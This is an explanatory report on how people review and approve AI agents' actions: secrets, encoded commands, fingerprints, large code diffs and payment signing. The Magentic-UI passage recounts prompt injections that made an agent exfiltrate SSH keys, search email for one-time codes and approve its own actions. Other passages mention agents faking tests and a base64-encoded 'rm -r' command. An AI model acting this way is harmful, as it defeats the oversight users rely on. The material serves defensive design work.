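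Showing reviewers a full key wouldn't help them much, because few people know their own keys by sight and a random string doesn't reveal which account it opens. Some products leave the last four characters visible, so a careful reviewer with a list of keys and enough time can look the key up. Masking a key therefore hides little that the reviewer could use, as long as the prompt supplies the facts they need to decide.

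### What to show in place of the value

A person can judge who a credential belongs to, what it permits, where the agent will send it and when it expires. A prompt with those facts might read: "Send the finance team's reporting key to api.acme-billing.example. The key can read invoices but can't change them or make payments. It expires at 18:00 today."

If the request names the key's owner, the user can notice that a marketing task has no reason to use a finance key. The key's permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do, and its expiry time limits how long the mistake can last. The destination usually matters most, because sending a genuine key to the wrong address exposes it to whoever controls that address.

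These facts should come from the system that issued the key, not from the agent. Sometimes no record of them exists, for example when somebody pasted a key into a settings file years ago. The prompt should then show the key's permissions as unknown, and replacing the key is the better remedy.

People also misjudge destinations that they can read. *Real humans, simulated attacks* (Cranor, 2017) describes a 2008 laboratory study in which researchers sent shoppers a fake Amazon email. Most of them fell for it, and one explained that amazonaccounts.net "is a genuine address". Software should therefore check the destination against the one on record before it asks anyone to approve the action. The Model Context Protocol (2026) has a similar rule for the credentials that identify an application. The application must store them under the name of the login server that issued them and must not reuse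 them with another. Anthropic has also given its automated reviewer rules about where agents may access and share secrets, and a ban on sending them outside.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Masking a key on the screen doesn't remove it from the agent's context (the text the model works from), so a prompt injection can still make the agent copy the key into a message. Three designs reduce this risk, and a product can combine them.

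One is to give the agent a reference to the secret, which a separate credential service resolves:

1. The user stores the key once in the credential service, under a name such as `billing-reporting`.
2. The agent writes a tool call with that name where the key would go.
3. The service checks that this agent may use this key at this destination. If the action needs approval, the prompt shows the owner, permissions, destination and expiry from the service's records.
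4. The service puts the real key into the outgoing request.
5. The service removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

An agent that has only a key's name can't leak the key, but it can still misuse it. Injected instructions to download every invoice work just as well with the name as with the key. The service also holds many keys in one place, so a break-in there would be worse than the loss of any one of them.

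Short-lived tokens limit that misuse. The service exchanges its long-lasting credential for a temporary one that covers only the current task, such as reading March's invoices for the next 15 minutes. A thief who gets the token can't read April's invoices or use it tomorrow. But 15 minutes is long enough for a program to copy all of March's invoices, and if a token allows deletion, a thief can delete files in a second. The permissions also can't be narrower than the ones the online service offers, so if a billing system has only "read everything" and "full access", even the narrowest token lets its holder read everything.

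The third design hands the login step to the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) covers how a server, the program that provides a tool, may ask the user for information. It distinguishes two modes. In form mode, the user types answers into the application that runs the agent. Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, although they may ask for a name or an email address. For secrets they must use URL mode, which the protocol introduced in November 2025:

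1. The server sends a web address and a short explanation of why it needs the user.
2. The application shows the full address, makes the domain clear and waits for consent. It must not load the page in advance.
3. The user logs in or enters the key on that page, in a browser whose contents neither the application nor the model can inspect.
4. The server stores the resulting credential under the user's identity and uses it for later requests.

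A person has a fair chance of getting the approval in the second step right, because it concerns a single page at a named address. However, the user's "accept" means only that they agreed to open the page. A log of that answer doesn't show whether they finished logging in or what permissions they granted.

The Agent Client Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting applications such as code editors to agents, adopted the same two modes in July 2026. If an application can't open a secure page, the agent must use another safe method or let the operation fail, and must not fall back to a form. Without that rule, developers might have the agent ask for the key in the chat.

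Both standards depend on developers following them. A hostile server can still send a form that asks for a password, but a user who knows the rule can refuse. The victim of another attack cannot detect it from the login page, because the page is genuine. Alice starts connecting her session to an outside service, then sends the login link to Bob. When Bob logs in, the server attaches his account to Alice's session. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to verify that the person who finishes the login is the one who started it.

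### Approval before the agent types

Some agents operate a web browser and may need to type personal details into a page. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of this kind. Its developers sorted the agent's actions into three groups: those that always need a person's approval, such as uploading a file; those that never need it, such as scrolling; and those for which a language model decides whether to ask, such as clicking a button. The model is instructed to require human approval for typing "potentially sensitive information", and the user answers yes or no.

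Asking before the agent types makes sense, because a web page can record text as it arrives, before anyone presses "submit". Refusing keeps a password from the website but not from the model, which already has it in context when the agent proposes to type it. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company has received the password too.

When asked for approval, the user can see which page is open in the agent's browser and judge whether the request fits the task. That is enough to stop an agent from giving a date of birth to a recipe site. But the user can't see what the site will do with the information, and may not recognise a good imitation of a login page. If the text is a masked password, they can't check that it is the right one.

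Deciding what counts as sensitive is also difficult. Mozannar and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried the prototype. Two wanted the convenience of an agent that knew their passwords, two wanted full control over such information, and another was uneasy about giving the agent even a zip code.

Users of Magentic-UI can take over the browser and type the secret themselves. This is less private than URL mode, because the prototype sends screenshots of its browser, including whatever the user enters, to the model's provider. Most sites hide a password behind dots, but a card number or a one-time code may be readable in the screenshots. The browser also stays logged in. Mozannar and colleagues point out that if the user had logged in to Google during an earlier task, the agent could grant a malicious site extensive permissions without asking.

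The prototype's developers tested it on 24 attack scenarios, and none of the attacks succeeded under the default settings. In one, the agent asked to read a private SSH key, but the attempt failed even if the user approved it, because the key wasn't in the sandbox. With the protections switched off, injected instructions got the agent to send out SSH keys, search email for one-time codes, and log in to its own control page to approve its own actions. The developers ran the tests in April and May 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer attacks. But keeping the key out of the sandbox is a stronger protection than the approval prompt, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's.

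### Decoding before display

Encoded text is easier to deal with than a secret, because software can usually turn it back into something readable. Suppose an agent working on a billing project proposes this command:

`echo bWtkaXIgcmVwb3J0cw== | base64 -d | sh`

The command decodes the string in the middle and runs the result. In base64, each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, which takes six bits, so four characters carry 24 bits, or three bytes. The first four characters, `bWtk`, stand for 27, 22, 45 and 36, or 011011, 010110, 101101 and 100100 in binary. Regrouping these bits into eights gives 01101101, 01101011 and 01100100, or 109, 107 and 100, the standard codes for the letters m, k and d. The remaining characters decode the same way, with the equals signs as padding, and the whole string decodes to `mkdir reports`.

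The harness can do this instantly and show: "Create a folder named reports in the billing project. Command, decoded from base64: `mkdir reports`."

The string `cm0gLXIgcmVwb3J0cw==` has the same length and differs only in its first five characters. It decodes to `rm -r reports`, which deletes the folder and everything in it. A reviewer who saw only the encoded versions would have no reason to treat them differently.

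The harness should then run the text it displayed. If it passes the original string to a different decoder, that decoder may produce different text. The decoded text may contain another encoded string, so the harness should repeat the decoding up to a fixed limit.

Some data can't be shown as readable text. If it is an image, the approval prompt can display it. If the harness can't identify the data, the safest default is to refuse the action and tell the agent to resubmit the data in plain form. This is easy when the agent wrote the string itself, since it presumably started with the plain text. Encrypted backups and digital signatures are legitimate exceptions, which the designer should handle with a rule about which files may go where. Payment requests need a decoder for the specific service's format.

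Readable text can still mislead. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, and the Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a. A prompt should print a visible marker for invisible characters. It should also label letters from one alphabet that appear inside a word written in another, but not every Cyrillic letter, because that would annoy people who write in Russian.

The internet's naming system stores non-Latin domain names in a form called Punycode, which begins with "xn--". The address `xn--80ak6aa92e.com` can appear on screen as a name that looks like apple.com. A check for mixed alphabets would miss it, because all five letters of the name are Cyrillic. The Model Context Protocol recommends a warning for addresses that contain Punycode. It also recommends highlighting the domain, which helps with addresses such as `github.com.files.example`, where the owner of `files.example`,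 not GitHub, controls the page.

### Comparing fingerprints by eye

A hash is a short string calculated from a file or a key. Nobody can decode it, and a change to the original almost certainly changes the hash. A fingerprint is the hash of a cryptographic key, and people use it to check that they are dealing with the right person or machine. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, prints a fingerprint on the first connection to a server and asks whether to continue. *Checking SSH host keys and their fingerprints* (2023) gives an example that starts `SHA256:Ee41bYUsblt5` and runs to 43 characters after the colon. To answer properly, the user has to get the correct fingerprint from somewhere else and compare the two.

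Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, tested how well people compare key fingerprints. They showed 1,047 people recruited online a business card beside a phone, each with a fingerprint on it, and asked whether the two matched. Each person made 40 comparisons that counted toward the results, four of which were attacks. The fake fingerprints agreed with the real ones in 80 of 112 bits, including the beginning and end, where people tend to look.

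| Format | How an example begins | Attacks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f) | 18e2 55fd b51b | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| Words from the PGP list | locale voyager waffle | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | ddrf l7nv dpea | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds |
| Numbers | 2016 507 6420 | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Words from the Peerio list | bates talking duke | 5.7% | 8.7 seconds |
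| Generated sentences | Your line works for | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

Sentences clearly worked better than hexadecimal, but the differences among the three worst formats could be due to chance. Conditions also favoured detection, since participants knew the task was about security and had nothing else to do, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed an obvious mismatch. In a pilot study, people caught more attacks when attacks were more frequent. Nobody detected an attack in under four seconds, which is half the average time Yan's participants spent on a whole approval prompt.

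People did worse when comparing fingerprints was part of another job. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017), 661 people played an accountant updating employees' Social Security numbers in a database. They had to compare fingerprints for each of 30 employees, and one of the 30 comparisons was an attack. Between 6% and 72% of attacks succeeded, depending on the fingerprint format and how people compared them.

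The experiment covered five text formats and three kinds of picture. According to Cranor, one of the researchers, the text formats had similar error rates, while the pictures were quicker to compare but varied more. People missed the most attacks when the fingerprints were drawings of unicorns. They also made more mistakes picking the matching fingerprint from several options than answering "same" or "different". The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that a better format would make comparison by eye reliable.

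A person approving an agent's action usually has less information than these participants, who could see both fingerprints. For example, a prompt to start a container image shows one hash and nothing to compare it with.

### Leaving the comparison to software

A program can compare two complete hashes instantly, and it rejects a near match as reliably as an obvious mismatch. After the first connection, SSH checks the server's key against a stored copy and reports an error if the key has changed. The first-connection prompt now offers "yes/no/[fingerprint]", so a user who has the correct fingerprint can paste it in for the program to compare.

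For the container image, the harness would look up the expected hash, compare it with the actual one, and then show the message "Start report-builder 2.3 from Acme. The image matches the hash in Acme's signed release list." The reviewer only has to decide whether Acme's report-builder is the program they want. If the hashes differ, the harness should stop without requesting approval, because the reviewer can't tell a harmless discrepancy from an attack.

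The expected hash has to come from somewhere that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter. If the hash and the file come from the same web page, someone who replaces the file can also replace the hash. When there is no record to compare against, the prompt should display that fact instead of presenting the hash as evidence. SSH has this weakness the first time a user connects to a server. If the user accepts an impostor's key, SSH saves it and trusts it in later connections.

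A matching hash also doesn't show that the program is safe. If someone inserts malicious code into Acme's build before the company signs the release, the hash will still match, and the reviewer will see a familiar name and a successful check.

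## Reviewing large code changes

Unlike a hash, a diff shows the reviewer its contents, usually in a language they know. It therefore tends to pass the first two of the four questions for checkable actions. It often fails the other two, because the effect of a line depends on things outside the diff and a long diff takes more time to read than reviewers have.

Suppose an agent adds the line `delete_accounts(inactive_days=90)` to a company's nightly clean-up script. A reviewer can't tell from this line how many accounts it would delete, or whether the company has promised customers that it would keep their accounts for a year. The reviewer also can't tell what counts as inactive, because that is defined in another file, which the diff leaves out because the agent didn't change it.

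According to *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), programmers have to gather the information they need for a review from issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and test reports. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners, distinguishes "reviewability" from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains its purpose or shows that it works, while an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author says what it does and what is still uncertain. Respondents were willing to spend time on AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

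### Fifteen hours for 3,000 lines

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports on an organisation whose programmers inspected each other's code at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. At that rate, a 3,000-line diff would take about 15 hours, or about two working days, to review. If the same success rate applied, the reviewer would still miss nearly a third of the defects.

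Older advice is even more cautious. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which draws on research into code inspection, gives a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour and a limit of two hours per inspection. The 3,000-line diff would then need 15 to 30 hours, spread over at least eight sittings.

People who review code faster seem to miss many more errors. In a 1991 study that the spreadsheet paper cites, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% when they read 750. At the faster rate, a person would finish 3,000 lines in four hours but find about a fifth as many errors. Simple code may explain some of the gap, since it is faster to read and has fewer errors, but two other studies in the same review also found that hurried inspectors caught fewer errors.

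Few people have 15 hours to review one change. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so a 3,000-line diff would take up all of their review time for 1.5 to 2.5 weeks. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each approval prompt, which is enough time to review less than half a line at 200 lines an hour.

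The calculation is too pessimistic for many diffs because not every line needs the same care. A reviewer can skim renamed variables and program-generated files. But even if these made up two thirds of the diff, the remaining 1,000 lines would still take five hours.

### Code that passes the checks and is wrong

Most people accept a large code change from an agent if it passes the automated tests and looks reasonable. *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of everyday AI use and programming mentioned earlier, used a controlled experiment to measure how well this works.

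The 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, and the agent wrote one function per task. Participants had to get each function to pass a set of checks before handing it over, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a planted defect.

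The researchers got usable results for 71 of the tasks with a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| Task | Hidden defect | What would reveal it | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | A class that starts just as another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 |
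| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | Readings that arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Kept tags that differ only in capitals | "HIIT" and "hiit" together | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

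The hardest defect to find was a single extra character, `<=` where the code needed `<`. Neither version looks wrong, so a reader has to check the requirements to find out what should happen when one class begins at the moment another ends.

Participants usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An "Are you sure?" prompt would therefore have changed very little.

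Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But they often reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand what the evidence meant. One participant, who ran the tests and the checks, reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

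People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slowing people down would help, since repairing a function also takes time. But people also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), as you would expect if they were reading and thinking, so counting clicks and keystrokes would be a bad measure of how carefully somebody reviews.

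A recent visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a hidden defect came directly after a task whose code had failed the checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. But the second result comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all later tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%), so designing a product around this effect would be a mistake.

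Telling people their results looks more promising. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate on hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of that rise. Programming skill also seemed to help, unlike technical expertise in the HAT-Lab study. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small.

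These were single functions with a written list of requirements next to them. A large diff contains many functions, and the requirements may be unwritten. Professionals working on code they know well might do better than these participants, but the study provides no evidence that they could do so as quickly as people answer an approval prompt.

### More code, fewer comments

Meanwhile, the amount of code awaiting review is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, output, measured as accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month, had nearly doubled, and the additional changes were larger than before. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes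 than human review, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Developers later reversed or repaired changes at a steady rate, which is the best evidence that there is no need for alarm. Perhaps much of the earlier review caught little, or the automated reviewers had taken over the useful part. But the rate reflects only problems that somebody noticed. A security flaw that lets strangers read customer records can go unnoticed for years, and the study ended soon after output doubled.

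Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in public AI projects. They counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of accepted changes in 2,135 code repositories. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to about 1.4 (36% of the early 2024 level) for changes with detectable AI involvement and about 1.8 (46%) for the rest. Both groups are compared with the same early 2024 rate because the researchers' methods detected no AI-assisted changes in that period.

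People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, roughly the same share as before. Reviewers opened and approved most changes, but they wrote less about each line.

Bodkin and colleagues call this suggestive of falling attention, but the measure can't show what a reviewer understood, because someone may study a change closely and have nothing to say. Comments also become rarer when software fixes formatting and simple mistakes before a person looks. The count of lines includes generated files, so a large increase in those would lower the rate even if reviewers behaved as before. The comparison between AI-assisted changes and the rest is also unreliable, since some popular tools leave no trace and their code is counted with the rest.

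Newman and colleagues offer a more positive explanation for some of the decline. In their survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. One comment that a feature solves the wrong problem may be more useful than ten about variable names. But the same developers also said that more and larger changes led to fatigue and shallow review, so both explanations are probably partly true.

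### Splitting the change

The obvious remedy is to make each change smaller. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Google's guidance calls 100 lines a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large, and that the rules for stable Linux releases limit changes to 100 lines. It also cites two studies in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes.

Splitting a 3,000-line change into thirty parts of 100 lines lets a person finish each part while still concentrating, and refuse one without throwing away the other 29. The total reading time is still 15 hours, because each part takes half an hour at 200 lines an hour. An agent can easily do the splitting, so a harness could return any diff above a set size for the agent to resubmit in parts.

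How the agent divides the work matters as much as the size. If it puts 900 lines of renaming into a separate change, a program can confirm that the change does nothing else, and a person can concentrate on the remaining code. Cutting the diff every 100 lines may separate a function from the only code that calls it. Somebody also has to review the combined result, because changes that look harmless separately can cause harm together, as with cumulative violations. For example, one change might add a function that exports customer records, and another two days later might connect it to a public web page.

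### Writing down what the code must do

A person who can't check 3,000 lines of code may be able to check twenty sentences about what the code should do. These sentences can be written as executable specifications, which are requirements that a computer can run as tests. For the billing task above, one specification might be that a member with a $20 charge and a $20 refund owes nothing. A billing manager who has never programmed can judge whether that is right, and the code that ignored refunds would fail the test.

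Zietsman (2026) compared such specifications with model reviewers in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug per function. The specifications caught all 15 bugs, which isn't surprising because their author knew where the bugs were. The reviewers' failures are more informative. The reviewers found every textbook mistake but struggled when the code broke a professional rule that couldn't be inferred from the code. In the third experiment, one function accepted a type of medical code as a main diagnosis when the rules don't allow it, and none of four models noticed in any of five attempts. Another function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude confirmed the wrong values as correct every time.

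A human reviewer who doesn't know the rule would presumably miss these bugs too. The remedy is for someone who knows the rule to write it down. Zietsman discovered this by accident when comments left in the code stated the correct rule, which gave the reviewers something to compare the code with. He had to remove the comments and start again.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and every hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed some tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with tests for judging the solutions, has the same weakness. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the solutions that passed the original tests.

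An agent that writes the tests as well as the code can build the same misunderstanding into both. Bodkin and colleagues also list faked tests among the known kinds of agent misbehaviour. A person should therefore approve the specification first, and the harness should then stop the agent from editing it. The reviewer reads a short document carefully, and the computer compares the code with it.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

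Some of the best controlled evidence on reviewers' attention predates coding agents. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a common, easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told them the change contained one, a significant portion of those who had missed it could find it. Many evidently knew how to spot the vulnerability but weren't using that knowledge.

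In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment from the same period, 37% of participants found one planted vulnerability and 53% found another. Developers who were asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure comes from a statistical model and is probably an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that eight times as many people succeeded, but the effect was still large. One participant who missed a flaw said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

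This is a reason to give a reviewer one specific job, such as "Check whether this change lets anyone see another customer's invoices," rather than "Review this change." Some participants in *Less is More* also received a checklist, but the eightfold gain came from the instruction and isn't evidence that adding a checklist helps. A long checklist may even bring back the original problem, since a reviewer with forty items to tick has no single thing to focus on.

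A narrow question can also lead reviewers to miss other problems. A reviewer searching for data leaks may overlook a wrong refund, so important changes need more than one question, and possibly more than one person. No instruction can help a reviewer find a vulnerability in a file that the diff doesn't show, or in the 2,000 lines that the reviewer never reaches.

### Adding a model reviewer

Many teams have a model review each change before a person sees it, because a model can read 3,000 lines in minutes. The reviewing model mainly produces written comments that a programmer can use, unlike a model that approves or blocks an agent's individual commands.

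Shen and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's models on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. They labeled 55 of the changes wrong, though all 55 had passed the original tests. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort. All nine combinations of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

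Across all nine combinations, the model accepted a wrong change in 290 reviews, and in 111 of those its written feedback identified the defect. A harness that uses only the verdict would discard that information and let the change through.

Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses models to review code, which makes the disappointing result easier to believe. But the labels are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, a model that examined the original bug report judged that the report didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked. A reviewer who notices such a failure may be right to approve the change anyway.

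A filter that misses some wrong changes still has some value. If about 17% of incoming changes are wrong, the best combination in the study would reduce the share among accepted changes to about 9%. Showing people the findings would be even more useful. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input that produces the wrong output. Someone who can't check a whole diff can run that input and see what happens.

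People may also rely on the model too much. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject nine small changes with advice from GPT-4o, an older model. When the advice came with reasons, participants followed it 89% of the time. They reported the most trust when the explanations were more detailed and linked to particular lines, but they didn't take significantly longer to decide. The experiment didn't establish whether they were right to agree so often, but it suggests that a person's approval after reading a model's recommendation isn't an independent check. Asking for the person's judgement before showing the recommendation would keep that judgement independent.

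Using a model as a reviewer does not necessarily reduce the burden on people either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Respondents rated other strategies as more helpful, including organisational support for review and moving work back to the author. One recommendation is that authors go through a model's comments and fix the problems before asking a colleague to review the change.

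### Testing whether anyone understood it

All of these remedies leave open whether the person who approved a change knew what it did. Bodkin and colleagues propose finding out by asking. Their comprehension audit, which they designed for companies that use AI to develop AI, works roughly like an oral exam:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, partly at random, and study it without telling the people responsible.
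2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material.
3. The people responsible explain the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for their decisions. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap.

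An invented example in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has had people review every change to its system for ranking experiments. The team describes the system fluently and says it excludes unfinished runs. When someone asks them to point to that rule in the code, they discover that an unfinished run gets an average score for whatever is missing and so can win.

A company can discover a widespread problem by auditing a small random sample of its work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits all miss the problem is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. Rare failures are much harder to find. If only 5% of the work would fail, the company needs 90 audits to reach the same certainty.

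Nobody has piloted the idea yet, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade or whether teams that pass write safer code. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. An ordinary software team could try something much quicker, such as picking one approved change a week and asking the approver what the code does when its input is missing or wrong. Both methods question approvers after the approval, so they can show a team that its approvals mean little, but they would not have stopped the clean-up script from deleting accounts on the first night.

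## Approving payments and signed transactions

A payment request is far shorter than a large code change, and its important facts fit in two sentences. An agent that handles invoices might ask: "May I pay Acme Ltd £1,240 for invoice 318, once, before 18:00 today? Acme won't be able to take any further payments." That covers the recipient, the amount, the operation (a single payment), the permissions it grants (none) and the expiry time. Anyone with the invoice can check it in under a minute.

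People tend to look at the first two facts, the name and the amount, but the other three can matter more. A single payment of £1,240 to Acme has the same name and amount as permission for Acme to collect £1,240 whenever it likes. Some approvals move no money but give someone else control of the whole account. In February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that transferred no funds itself but cost the company more than $1.4 billion.

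### What a raw contract call hides

On the Ethereum blockchain, people move most assets other than ether, its own currency, by calling smart contracts. These are programs that hold and transfer assets according to fixed rules. A wallet is an app or device that stores the user's private key and uses it to sign each call. Nobody can reverse a transaction afterwards, so the approval step is the last chance to stop a mistake.

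Suppose an agent proposes paying a supplier 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The call goes to the USDC contract and carries 136 hexadecimal digits:

- The first eight, `a9059cbb`, identify the function, which is called "transfer".
- The next 64 hold the supplier's address, with zeros in front.
- The last 64 hold the amount. They end in `05f5e100`, which is 100,000,000, because the contract counts in millionths of a token.

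If the first eight digits were `095ea7b3`, the function would be "approve". No money would move, but the supplier could later take up to 100 USDC. If the last 64 digits were all `f`, there would be no practical limit on the amount. The permission would last until the user cancelled it. A reviewer who checked the call's destination would still see the USDC contract, not the supplier.

Blind signing means approving such a request when the signing device doesn't show its real content in readable form. Criminals exploit it by presenting a spending permission as a harmless login. According to the research firm Four Pillars, phishing attacks on wallets took about $83.85 million from 106,106 victims in 2025, or roughly $790 each.

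### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit kept the stolen ether in a cold wallet, which stays offline for safety. On 21 February 2025, Bybit staff set out to make a routine transfer of some of it to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet and funds daily withdrawals. The cold wallet was a smart contract from the company Safe, and it required at least three people to sign each transaction. Attackers had tampered with the web page the signers used, so it displayed the routine transfer while their wallets received a different transaction to sign.

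Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compare the two messages:

| Field | What the signers believed they approved | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Ether to send | The amount of the transfer | 0 |
| Data | None | A call to a function named "transfer", with an amount of 0 |
| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

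The operation field determined whether the message was harmless or disastrous. An ordinary call runs the other contract's code on that contract's records, while a delegatecall runs it on the wallet's records. Bybit's wallet kept the address of its own program in the first slot of its records, and the attackers' "transfer" function wrote a new address there instead of transferring anything.

Because the operation was set to 1, that function replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet. The attackers then used their new program to take everything, including 401,347 ether. If the operation had been set to 0, the function would have changed the attackers' own contract instead, and Bybit would have lost nothing.

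It isn't clear whether the signers were careless or were given a request they couldn't check. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis says they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful look at the data and the operation field could have prevented the theft. But they point out that Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall in January, so a 1 in the operation field, which marks a delegatecall, wasn't enough to show that something was wrong.

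Decoding the data might even have reassured the signers, since the result would have included the word "transfer". To catch the attack, a signer had to know what a delegatecall can do and then find out what the code at an unfamiliar address did. An expert could do that in an hour, but most people approving a routine transfer could not. The request therefore failed the second of the four questions for checkable actions and, even after decoding, the third.

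### Three signatures and one display

Requiring several signatures works well against a thief who steals one person's key. It can also help catch mistakes if the signers check different things. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a bad transaction, at least one of them will notice 94% of the time. Bybit's signers weren't independent, because they all relied on the same web page. It showed each of them a plausible transfer, and additional signers using that page would have seen the same transfer.

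*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by the security company Trail of Bits, identifies reliance on one display as a likely weakness, although the company inferred parts of Bybit's setup from public information. It also describes the theft as part of a series that includes attacks on the exchange WazirX ($230 million) and the lending service Radiant Capital ($50 million).

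Radiant's developers did more checking than most people would. They simulated the transaction and looked at it in Safe's interface, and both showed a normal transaction. But their signing devices received a request to hand over ownership of Radiant's contracts. Malware on a developer's computer could defeat both checks, so they were less independent than they looked.

If a company has two managers approve an agent's payments, and both read a description that the agent wrote, an error in the description will mislead them both. One of them should look at the payment in the bank's system, or compare the account number with the one on the supplier's contract.

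### How much a readable request helps

Qin and Duan tested readable requests in their January 2026 wallet study. The study began with the survey of 50 users mentioned earlier, in which 64% said they mainly trust familiar wallets or brands and 32% said they rely on contract data.

The researchers then showed 30 people eight simulated requests from MetaMask, a popular wallet, and asked whether they would sign each one. Thirteen people (43.3%) signed an ordinary spending request and 12 (40.0%) signed a phishing request. Participants also gave the two requests similar risk ratings (2.93 and 3.10 out of 5), which suggests that they could hardly tell them apart. Twelve people signed a request for unlimited spending, even though the group rated it much riskier (4.33).

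In the main experiment, 128 people who had used a wallet before each judged six requests. Half saw MetaMask's usual display. The others also saw a plain-language summary, with the important fields highlighted and a coloured label for low, medium or high risk.

| Request | Risk | Signed with the usual display | Signed with the summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
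| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens to another blockchain | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

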